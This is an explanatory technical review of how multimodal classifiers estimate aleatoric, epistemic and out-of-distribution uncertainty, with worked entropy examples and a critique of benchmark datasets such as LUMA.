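# Benchmarks for Uncertainty in Multimodal Classification: Separating Aleatoric, Epistemic and Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty

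## The three kinds of uncertainty and how classifiers report them

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how far to trust a model's predictions. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and uncertainty quantification gives each answer a number that is low when the answer is probably right and high when the model is close to guessing. Much recent research tries to split that number by cause, because different causes call for different responses. A multimodal classifier takes several types of input, or modalities, such as images, text and audio. Each modality can be a source of uncertainty, but an example with a single camera is enough to introduce the causes.

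Suppose a nature reserve uses a classifier to label trail camera photographs as deer, fox, badger or lynx. Its training set had thousands of pictures each of deer, foxes and badgers, but only a dozen of lynxes. One night it gets three photographs wrong. The first shows an animal so blurred by its own speed that it could be a fox or a badger. The second shows a lynx, sharp and well lit. The third shows a drone that has come down in front of the lens.

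A zoologist could identify the smear no better than the classifier, and more training pictures of foxes and badgers would not help, so the remedy is to take a new picture. Any zoologist could name the lynx, and more training pictures of lynxes would teach the classifier to do the same. The classifier has no correct answer available for the drone, so it should reject the input. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) use a similar contrast in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, between an object hidden from view and an unfamiliar one in plain sight. Asking a human expert to label the hidden object wastes the expert's time, but the expert may well label the unfamiliar one correctly.

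### Aleatoric, epistemic, out-of-distribution

The smear is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the label that remains, given the available inputs, however much training data the model has. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, describes it as the uncertainty that someone with perfect knowledge of the true distribution p(y|x) would still face. This distribution is the frequency with which each label y goes with an input x. If foxes and badgers produce that smear equally often, p(y|x) is one half for each.

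Blur is only one source. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists sensor noise, inherently random processes, and annotators who disagree or make mistakes, so the labels may be noisy as well as the inputs. The notes compare this to measuring a table with a ruler. Averaging many readings may give a better estimate of the table's length, but the next reading will be as noisy as the last. Textbooks often call this uncertainty irreducible, which is true only for a fixed set of inputs. Adding a recording of the animal's call, for example, might resolve it.

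The lynx is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more or better training data would reduce. Small training sets, rare classes and gaps in the variety of examples all raise it. Valdenegro-Toro describes a network that has seen one cat and a hundred dogs, and that fails on many cats until someone retrains it with more cat pictures. The same notes include a less obvious source, a mismatch between the model's structure and the process that produced the data, which a better model may fix. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how machine-learning researchers and physicists use the term, points out that the former usually use it more narrowly, for uncertainty about the model's parameters after training.

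*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to a distinction between probability as the stable frequency of an event and probability as a degree of belief. The terms then spread to the study of uncertainty in modelling and reached machine learning in the 2010s. The standard introduction for machine learning readers is *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019).

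The drone is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a source or class absent from the training data. An ordinary classifier has no output for such inputs. It makes what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed set assumption, that no classes exist beyond those in the training set, and its four probabilities sum to one for any input.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes where an input came from, while "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe doubt about its label. Most researchers connect them by treating OOD detection as a use of epistemic uncertainty. For example, a network trained without any examples of drones should have high epistemic uncertainty when it is given one. In *probly*, a software library with a benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe OOD detection as the most common proxy for the quality of epistemic estimates, but whether it is a good proxy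 remains open to dispute.

### Entropy and how to split it

A classifier's raw outputs are logits, one unbounded score for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and these serve as class probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out such a list of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Here K is the number of classes, and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is ln K, which is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

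The entropy of a single network's output cannot separate the causes of uncertainty. A network may output (0.5, 0.5) for fox and badger because it has seen thousands of similar blurry images, half of them foxes, or because it has seen nothing like the image. Telling these cases apart requires comparing its output with those of other networks that fit the training data just as well. If the data determine the class probabilities, plausible networks agree, even when the probabilities are equal. Otherwise, they may disagree.

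The information-theoretic decomposition turns this idea into arithmetic. Take several networks, the members of an ensemble, and run the same input through all of them. The entropy of their averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric estimate. What is left over is the epistemic estimate:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

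The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if we knew which member to trust.

Two members and two classes are enough to see it work. If both members output (0.5, 0.5), the average is also (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each member's own entropy is 0.693 too, so nothing remains for disagreement. Now let one member output (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The average is again (0.5, 0.5) and the total again 0.693, but each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056. The remaining 0.637 is disagreement. Less extreme members give a mixture:

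| Member A | Member B | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |

This decomposition can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. The total cannot exceed ln K, so an aleatoric estimate at that ceiling forces the epistemic estimate to zero, even if the model has learned very little. The epistemic estimate also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members. With five members, it can reach at most 1.609 nats, even on a thousand-class problem where the total can reach 6.908. Members with the same structure can share a wrong assumption and agree on a mistake, which makes the epistemic estimate low when it should be high. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*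 (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together in practice.

### Where the members come from

Ideally, the members would be draws from the posterior, the probability distribution over network weights given the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it.

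A deep ensemble trains the same architecture several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. Each run settles on a different solution of about equal accuracy. Valdenegro-Toro describes five members as typical; de Jong and colleagues used ten. The drawback is that every member needs its own training run and its own pass at test time.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units on each training pass so that the network does not rely on any particular few. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at test time and runs the same input through the network many times (fifty in de Jong and colleagues' experiments). Each pass counts as an ensemble member, and the decomposition applies unchanged.

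An evidential model uses a single network instead of an ensemble. The network runs once and outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of the K classes. The values αₖ = eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. This amounts to an infinite ensemble described by K numbers. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of class k as αₖ/S and the model's uncertainty as K/S, where S, the Dirichlet strength, is the sum of the α values.

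With two classes and 49 units of evidence for each, S is 100, the class probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), and the uncertainty, K/S, is 2/100 = 0.02. With no evidence, the probabilities are still (0.5, 0.5), but S is 2 and the uncertainty is 1. With 98 units for one class and none for the other, the probabilities are (0.99, 0.01) and the uncertainty is still 0.02. K/S therefore depends on the total evidence and not on how it is divided between the classes, which is roughly what one wants from an epistemic estimate.

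K/S differs from mutual information. The entropy decomposition also works on a Dirichlet distribution, and for the two-class model with no evidence it splits the total of 0.693 into an aleatoric 0.5 and an epistemic 0.193, while K/S is at its maximum. *LUMA* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of images, spoken words and short texts for testing uncertainty estimates, uses the average entropy as its evidential model's aleatoric estimate and K/S as its epistemic estimate. These two estimates are on different scales and do not add up to a total. Researchers dispute whether evidential models assign the right amounts of evidence, and Hofman and colleagues cite several critiques.

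The Gaussian-logits method splits the uncertainty before the softmax. For each class, the network outputs the mean of the logit and a variance around that mean. Each ensemble member or dropout pass gives its own mean and variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, extended this method from Monte Carlo dropout to ensembles and other methods. To turn either part into a single figure, they draw many sets of logits from a Gaussian with the averaged means and that part's variance, apply softmax to each draw, average the results and take the entropy. They recommend at least 100 draws and note that the two entropies do not sum to the total entropy.

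Epistemic entropy can also be high when the members agree, because both entropies start from the same averaged means. Suppose that every member outputs a mean logit of zero for both classes, with identical variances. The members agree, so the mutual information is zero. But the epistemic entropy is 0.693, because a softmax over equal logits gives (0.5, 0.5) before the variances are used. A high epistemic entropy from this method is therefore weak evidence of disagreement. The LUMA baselines for Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles use these entropies, so their epistemic figures do not measure mutual information.

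### Combining modalities

The same methods apply to several modalities. The simplest way to combine modalities is late fusion, in which a separate network classifies each one and a last step combines their outputs. In LUMA, that step averages the logits. For example, if a photograph gives logits of (3, 0) for fox and badger, the probability of fox is 0.95. If a sound recording gives (1, 0), the probability is 0.73. Averaging the logits gives (2, 0), so the fused probability of fox is 0.88. Evidential models can instead average the evidence for each class.

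One can apply the decomposition to the fused output or to each modality's output separately, which helps locate the source of the uncertainty. Averaging logits can also hide disagreement between modalities. For example, logits of (3, 0) and (0, 3) average to (1.5, 1.5), which gives the two classes equal probability, just as if each network had assigned them equal probability.

### Scoring an estimate

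An uncertainty estimate is useful if it is high for the right samples, and two standard scores measure this using only how it ranks them.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether an input is OOD. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three photographs of known animals get epistemic estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two photographs of unknown objects get 0.4 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one unknown and one known. The unknown object has the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

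An uncertainty score with a high AUROC can still be badly wrong on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. The entropy of the predicted probabilities separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97, yet some garments received very low uncertainty and some misshapen digits received high uncertainty. The test did not split entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts, so the AUROC cannot be used to judge whether the epistemic part had been isolated.

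Rank correlation suits reference quantities that vary by degree. It compares the order of the samples by estimated uncertainty with their order by the reference quantity, and ranges from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). Mucsányi and colleagues use it to compare uncertainty estimates with how much human annotators disagree about each image, since reducing that disagreement to yes or no would lose information. Neither score measures the magnitude of the estimates, so doubling every estimate leaves both scores unchanged.

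### No labels for uncertainty

Scoring an uncertainty estimate requires comparing the number a model reports with the true uncertainty it should track. Test sets include labels for measuring accuracy, but no dataset comes with the true uncertainty of each sample.

Labels allow a partial check called calibration, which requires that about 80 per cent of predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are correct. But calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input is calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for predictions that are likely to be right and those likely to be wrong. Comparing an ensemble's average prediction with labels also can't test whether the ensemble separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty correctly. The average is the same whether two members both output (0.5, 0.5), which indicates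 aleatoric uncertainty, or one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), which indicates epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data, so one can approximate it. If many people label the same input, their votes form a distribution that Hofman and colleagues regard as a reasonable proxy for p(y|x). Epistemic uncertainty, as Valdenegro-Toro stresses, has no such ground truth because it depends on the model. Two networks with different structures may learn different things from the same pictures, and each then has its own correct value for its epistemic uncertainty.

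The true uncertainties cannot be observed, so De Jong and colleagues deliberately change one and examine how the estimates respond. LUMA similarly provides tools for adding known amounts of uncertainty to a fairly clean dataset. A benchmark in this field therefore has to either create uncertainty (by corrupting labels or inputs, withholding training data or keeping whole classes out of training) or approximate it by collecting many human judgements of each sample. An intervention meant to change one kind of uncertainty may also change another.

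## Why adding a modality changes which uncertainty is irreducible

The simplest benchmark would give each test sample one aleatoric figure and compare every model's estimate with it. The argument that this is possible runs as follows:

1. Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data and does not depend on the model.
2. More data cannot reduce it.
3. So a benchmark can fix its value once, for every model.

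Both premises are standard. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, include them in the usual description of aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues rely on them when they expect this uncertainty to stay constant as the training set grows.

However, "more data" can mean more samples or more information about each sample, and the second premise holds only for more samples. Gala points out that another modality, a less noisy sensor or more careful annotators can reduce the uncertainty. Even the remedy for the blurred animal, which is to take a new picture, changes the input.

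Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data distribution p(y|x), so it depends on how x and y are chosen. If the nature reserve merged "fox" and "badger" into "small carnivore", the entropy of the smear would fall from 0.693 nats to zero without any change to the photograph. Gala points out that ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for "projectile" and "missile" and for "sofa" and "studio couch". An annotator may be unsure which label in each pair to use, however sharp the photograph is. The choice of x can also differ between models that start from the same file. A network that shrinks each photograph to 32 pixels square has less information than one that keeps the full resolution, so its p(y|x) may be more spread out.

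### An ambiguous picture and a spoken word

Suppose a photograph leaves cat and dog equally likely, so that the entropy is 0.693 nats. Now add a recording of someone naming the animal. For photographs like this one, let the word be right 95 per cent of the time, for cats and dogs alike. If the word is "cat", the probability of a cat becomes

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

and the entropy is

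−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199 nats.

The word "dog" gives the same entropy. About 0.49 nats that were irreducible given the image alone therefore become reducible once the classifier can use audio. How the recording fails also matters. If the word were always right when audible, but inaudible 5 per cent of the time, the average entropy would be only 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.035 nats.

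Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap along one feature and separate completely once a second is added. They also note that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls. A classifier with a new audio input that it has not yet learned to use will still output (0.5, 0.5) for the ambiguous photograph. Its total uncertainty is still 0.693, but 0.49 of that is now epistemic, because training on recordings would remove it.

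Earthquake researchers encountered a similar shift decades ago. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of methods for estimating seismic hazard, compares a model in which earthquakes occur at random across a region with one that includes individual faults whose number and position are unknown. Total uncertainty is about the same in both, but much more of it is epistemic in the model with faults.

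An ensemble can miss this shift. If none of its members uses the sound, they all predict (0.5, 0.5), and the whole 0.693 counts as aleatoric. This is correct for a classifier that has only the image but wrong for one that also has the recording, even though their outputs are identical.

With more modalities there are more figures to state. Let cats and dogs be equally common, and add a typed caption that is right 80 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the speaker's. The average entropy that remains is then:

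| Modalities available | Aleatoric uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.693 |
| Audio | 0.199 |
| Text | 0.500 |
| Image and audio | 0.199 |
| Image and text | 0.500 |
| Audio and text | 0.160 |
| Image, audio and text | 0.160 |

If a benchmark gave this photograph a single value of 0.693, it would penalize a model that used the recording and correctly reported 0.199. If the value were 0.160 instead, an image-only model that reported it would get full marks despite being badly overconfident. A benchmark therefore has to state aleatoric uncertainty separately for each non-empty subset of modalities, which means seven values for three modalities.

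These figures are averages, and an extra modality can raise the entropy of a single sample. Suppose another photograph makes a cat 95 per cent likely, but the word, which is equally reliable, is "dog". The two pieces of evidence cancel, and this conflict between modalities raises the entropy from 0.199 to 0.693. For photographs like that one, the word contradicts the more likely label about one time in ten. The other nine times it makes that label nearly certain, so the average entropy still falls, to 0.083.

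The figures also depend on measurements that are themselves uncertain. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their model of the randomness also has epistemic uncertainty. If a benchmark's designers checked 100 recordings and found 95 correct, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.89 to 0.98. The remaining entropy could then be between 0.10 and 0.35 nats.

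### The dispute over definitions

By 2009, structural safety engineers had accepted that whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. On this view, the 0.49 nats are epistemic for a team that can install microphones and aleatoric for a team that cannot.

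They still considered the distinction useful. It shows the modeller where more effort might help, and epistemic uncertainty can also make events depend on one another. If each of a hundred blurred photographs is equally likely to show a fox or a badger, a classifier will get about half right. If it has never learned what a lynx looks like, it may get a hundred lynxes wrong for the same reason. An average error rate hides that difference, which matters a great deal to anyone planning for the worst case.

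Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning researchers do not share a definition of epistemic uncertainty. They list seven schools of thought and show that some contradict each other on a simple example. A learner is estimating the probability that a label is 1, and its data have ruled out every value except 0 and 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining candidates would call it maximal, while those who define it by the number of candidates left would call it almost zero. A third group measures distance from the training data, so it cannot answer without knowing where the data lie.

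The entropy decomposition assigns 0.693 nats of epistemic uncertainty to the two-candidate learner, but only 0.193 to a learner that finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Counting models ranks them in the opposite order. Much of this argument also appears, in places word for word, in the ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, by the same three researchers, so the two sources should count as one piece of evidence.

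Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) provide independent support in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They find that "aleatoric" is used for several quantities that generally differ: the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data, the spread of the training data, the spread of the evaluation data, and the current average entropy of the members. They also compared the disagreement term with the fall in entropy that unlimited data would actually bring. They used two simple problems where exact calculation was possible and the model was certain to find the truth eventually. The match was poor with few observations and improved as the number grew from 1 to 1,000. So even a perfectly computed epistemic estimate can be far from the reducible uncertainty when data are scarce, which is when knowing that uncertainty is most useful.

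They propose defining the reducible part directly:

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited further data

This has a definite value once you specify a loss function (the penalty for each kind of mistake), a learning method, and a policy for collecting the additional data. Nobody has unlimited data, so they suggest that practitioners focus less on the full split and estimate how much a realistic amount of new data would help.

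Kirchhof and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, several dates are correct, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty also looks reducible and hence epistemic. One solution, which they take from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, is to call the uncertainty epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions and aleatoric from then on. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a new framework for interactive systems, while *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels uncertainty by its source instead.

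Fixing the setting removes much of the ambiguity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to that setting, which consists of the inputs, labels, model class and data distribution. Kirchhof and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the terms remain useful during training, especially for choosing which samples to label next, and ask only that researchers define them each time. The seismic panel likewise found that choosing a model class brought "some stability", but wanted the choice explained, because an equally valid one could lead to a different decision.

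For a multimodal benchmark, the reply works if "inputs" means what the model receives for each sample. Kirchhof and colleagues chose chatbots because adding a column to a table changes the set of possible inputs, which makes a change in uncertainty unsurprising. A chatbot's possible inputs are always strings of text, and a follow-up question only makes the string longer. Adding a microphone to an image classifier changes the set of possible inputs, as adding a column does. But if a classifier is built to accept any subset of image, audio and text, the set stays the same whether or not a sample includes a recording. Specifying which inputs such a model can accept therefore does not determine its aleatoric uncertainty, and the benchmark has to record which modalities accompanied each sample.

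The schools disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty even when the setting is fixed. They disagree about the learner with two candidates, for example, although its inputs and labels are fixed and its model class includes the truth. Benchmark designers can therefore report an aleatoric figure for each subset of modalities with some confidence, but for epistemic uncertainty they also have to specify which definition they are testing.

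### A model too simple for the data

The hardest case for a two-way split is misspecification, where no setting of the model's weights can reproduce the true p(y|x). Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. A multimodal example is a classifier that must decide whether a photograph shows the animal named by a spoken word. In this example, the four pairings of cat and dog are equally common, and the photographs and words are perfectly clear. The two inputs together determine the answer, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

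Suppose the classifier uses late fusion and averages the logits from the two modalities, as the LUMA baselines do. The word "cat" should shift the output towards "match" beside a cat and towards "mismatch" beside a dog, but with averaging it shifts the logits the same way in both cases. Such a model can do no better than output (0.5, 0.5) for every pair, with an entropy of 0.693, however much data it has.

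Some researchers count those 0.693 nats as aleatoric because unlimited data would not remove them from this class of models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count them as epistemic because a better class of models would remove them. They call this part model uncertainty and distinguish it from approximation uncertainty, the gap between the trained model and the best one in its class. Kirchhof and colleagues call it model bias and observe that a strict split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has no separate category for it.

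A third category seems the better choice for a benchmark because the remedy is different. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Its expected value on new samples is the sum of the true entropy, the extra loss of the best model in the class, and the further loss of the trained model. If the matching classifier has a loss of 0.80 after brief training, these parts are 0, 0.693 and 0.107. More training data can remove only the 0.107, and a better microphone would remove nothing. Changing the fusion step could remove the 0.693.

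Misspecification also makes the "irreducible" figure depend on how the training data were collected, as Bickford Smith and colleagues warn. Suppose 99 per cent of the training photographs show cats, and both words are still equally common. The averaging model now does best by treating every photograph as a cat. It answers "match" to the word "cat" and "mismatch" to "dog", each with 99 per cent confidence, so it is wrong about every photograph of a dog. Its entropy after training on unlimited data is 0.056 instead of 0.693. A model that could represent the interaction between picture and word would reach zero entropy and answer correctly with either training set.

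Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider deep networks flexible enough for model uncertainty almost to disappear. That may be true of the network that handles each modality, but it does not apply to a rigid rule for combining them. An ensemble does not reveal the problem, because all its members share the rule and, with balanced data, predict (0.5, 0.5). Benchmark designers who know the true entropy can detect it by training the model on increasingly large datasets. If the loss levels off well above that entropy, the model is too simple or its training has failed, and the gap is not aleatoric uncertainty.

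## Building clean, matched image, audio and text data

A benchmark designer who wants to raise uncertainty by a known amount has to start with data that contain very little of it. Suppose the designer gives 20 per cent of a set of fox and badger photographs the wrong label, intending to raise the entropy of the label from 0 to 0.500 nats. If annotators had already mislabelled 10 per cent, the combined error rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, because some of the new flips undo old mistakes. The entropy then rises by 0.248 nats, from 0.325 to 0.573, which is about half the intended increase. A model whose aleatoric estimate tracked the data perfectly would therefore seem to respond too weakly.

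With multimodal data, the designer must also be able to change one modality without changing the others. Otherwise, researchers who blur the images cannot tell whether a model lost confidence in the image alone or in every modality.

### Several descriptions of one photograph

Most research on uncertainty in fusion uses small "multi-view" datasets, where a view is any separate description of a sample. These are the most common ones:

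| Dataset | Samples | Views |
|---|---|---|
| HandWritten | 2,000 digits | Six sets of numerical features |
| Scene15 | 4,485 photographs of 15 kinds of scene | GIST, PHOG and LBP features |
| Caltech101 | 8,677 photographs in 101 classes | Features from two image networks |
| PIE | 680 photographs of 68 faces | Pixel intensity, LBP and Gabor features |
| CUB | 11,788 birds in 200 categories | Image and text features, or two sets of visual features |

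GIST features summarize the layout of a scene, PHOG features record the directions of its edges, and LBP features compare each pixel with its neighbours. All three come from the same picture, as do the views in every row except the last. CUB comes closest to having two modalities. In *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), one network extracted features from the bird photographs and another from written descriptions. But Bezirganyan and colleagues' paper on discounted belief fusion lists two visual descriptors as the views of CUB, so results on "CUB" from different papers may use different inputs.

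Features computed from a photograph cannot contain more information about the label than the photograph does. If the picture is ambiguous, a sixth set of features will not settle it. A model may nevertheless become more confident with every view it receives. Take the recording from the previous section, in which a speaker names the animal correctly 95 per cent of the time beside a photograph that leaves cat and dog equally likely. A model that receives two copies of the recording and treats them as independent witnesses computes

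0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.997

and reports an entropy of 0.019 nats. The true figure is still 0.199.

*Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses three cameras on a car to illustrate the risk of counting correlated views as separate evidence. Two face forward and show an empty road, while the third shows a cyclist. If the model treats the forward cameras as separate evidence, together they can outweigh the camera that shows the cyclist. The paper's method compares how much evidence each pair of views gives for each class, and discounts views whose evidence is similar. Under the strongest correlation tested, accuracy fell by 3.4 per cent with this method and by 7.5 to 35.7 per cent with representative older methods.

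Two views can give similar evidence because each is independently correct or because they repeat the same information. Similarity alone cannot distinguish these cases, and in the older datasets nobody knows how much of the agreement between views is redundant.

The usual way of adding uncertainty to these datasets is also hard to interpret. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to half of the test samples and treated them as out-of-distribution. *Dynamic Evidence Decoupling for Trusted Multi-view Learning* (2024) ran a similar test on one view of CUB, with noise at four intensities from 0.1 to 5. The model's uncertainty rose with the intensity, as it should.

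However, it is unclear which type of uncertainty rose. The birds still belong to classes in the training set, so this is sample noise by the definitions used here. Heavy noise hides the class, which raises aleatoric uncertainty, but it also produces feature values unlike any in the training data, which may raise epistemic uncertainty. The noise also does not correspond to anything a camera does. Blurring a photograph, for example, would change its GIST, PHOG and LBP features together, in ways that depend on the picture.

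Another intervention changes the features without destroying any information. *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (2026) multiplied each view's features at test time by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99. On LandUse, a dataset of aerial images, the model's accuracy fell from about 80 per cent in the ordinary test to 64–65 per cent with the rescaled features. Dividing by the same factor would restore every feature exactly, so the true aleatoric uncertainty did not change and the extra errors came from the model.

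These sets are also small, and some are nearly solved. The same model reached 99.1 per cent accuracy on HandWritten. Even if all 2,000 digits were used for testing, there would be only 18 mistakes to test an uncertainty estimate on.

### Real modalities with unknown noise

Larger collections with real modalities already existed. *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) includes 15 datasets covering 10 modalities, with tasks such as recognizing sarcasm from words, faces and voices. Its robustness tests flip and crop images, misspell text and remove whole modalities. Some tests affect several modalities together, as a real fault might. *MULTIBENCH++* (2025) continues this work in specialized domains.

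MultiBench measures how quickly accuracy falls as the inputs get worse, not whether a model's uncertainty rises by the right amount. Its original data also contain an unknown amount of noise. For example, one task is to predict share prices from other share prices, a signal that Liang and colleagues describe as weak. A designer who adds noise to such data cannot know the total amount of noise in the result.

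AV-MNIST, one of the 15 datasets, avoids much of this problem by pairing pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits from a separate collection. Each half can therefore be clean, and anyone can alter one without changing the other. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) goes further and pairs each CIFAR-10 photograph with its class name as text. Because the text gives the class, the aleatoric uncertainty given the text is exactly zero and the photograph is unnecessary.

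### Three sources for LUMA

LUMA applies the same idea to three modalities and 50 classes. Bezirganyan and colleagues built it in three parts:

1. The images come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of labelled colour photographs only 32 pixels square.
2. The audio consists of people saying the name of the class. The team cut these words out of three speech corpora and checked them with Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. Then 17 human annotators checked the recordings, with 71.61 per cent agreement.
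3. The texts are short passages about each class. Gemma-7B, an open-weight language model from Google, wrote them and also checked them.

Forty-two classes have 500 training samples and 100 test samples each, for totals of 21,000 and 4,200. The other eight classes are held out. The accompanying software can add noise to each modality, change the diversity of the training data and insert out-of-distribution samples. Bezirganyan and colleagues published the dataset at SIGIR 2025, a conference on information retrieval.

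The human check is weaker evidence of clean audio than it may seem. If 71.61 per cent is raw agreement, uncorrected for chance, it is only slightly above the 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²) expected from two annotators who each accept 80 per cent of clips at random.

The automatic checks have a different weakness, because they remove hard cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings are mumbled, and a speech recognizer gets 99 per cent of the clear words right but only 40 per cent of the mumbled ones. Keeping only the recordings it gets right leaves 891 clear and 40 mumbled ones. The mumbled share falls from 10 per cent to about 4, and the mumbled recordings that remain are those that are easy for a machine to recognize. This is partly intended, since the benchmark needs clean data, but it means that nearly all the difficulty in LUMA's audio has to come from noise that the designer adds later, and adding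 traffic noise to a clear word does not make it equivalent to a mumbled one.

Another problem is that Gemma both wrote and checked the texts. Its check can accept a passage that would puzzle a human reader, if Gemma can interpret the hints it wrote, and can reject one that a person would understand. The test set may therefore be unusually easy for a classifier built on a similar language model.

### Matched by class, not by sample

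LUMA matches its three modalities by class only. A sample of the class "dog" combines a photograph of a dog, a recording of a person saying "dog" and a passage about dogs in general. The recording and the passage have no connection to the particular dog in the photograph. In a dataset matched by sample, such as one that pairs each film's poster with its plot summary, the modalities share much more information than the class label.

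If the pairing within each class is random, the modalities are independent once the class y is known:

p(image, audio, text | y) = p(image | y) × p(audio | y) × p(text | y)

When the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then fuses the three modalities by multiplying the probabilities they give each class and rescaling the products to sum to one. If the audio and the text each make "cat" 95 per cent likely in a choice between cat and dog, the correct fused probability is 0.997. The same answer was wrong for two copies of one recording because, unlike the sources here, they were not independent.

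Three modalities need seven separate aleatoric figures, one for each non-empty subset, as argued in the previous section. With class-level matching, the designer can calculate four of these from the class probabilities for the three single modalities. The designer still has to know or approximate those three, which is hard for photographs. Independence also lets the designer muffle a recording without changing the image, and choose whether faults in different modalities occur together or separately.

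Multiplying probabilities means adding logits, but the LUMA baselines average the logits. If two modalities each favour "cat" with 95 per cent confidence, averaging their logits gives 95 per cent, while adding them gives 99.7 per cent. Both rules rank the classes the same way, but averaging makes the fused output too uncertain unless training scales the logits up. A comparison of fused uncertainties on LUMA can therefore reflect the fusion rule as much as the method for estimating uncertainty.

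Class-level matching rules out any interaction between modalities within a sample. LUMA's ordinary classification task therefore has no counterpart to the previous section's task, deciding whether a spoken word names the animal in a photograph, or to detecting sarcasm, where cheerful words and a flat voice together suggest something that neither does alone. A model that only adds up the contributions of its modalities is too simple for those tasks but has the correct structure for LUMA. A good result on LUMA is therefore weak evidence of how the model's uncertainty would behave when the answer depends on a combination of modalities.

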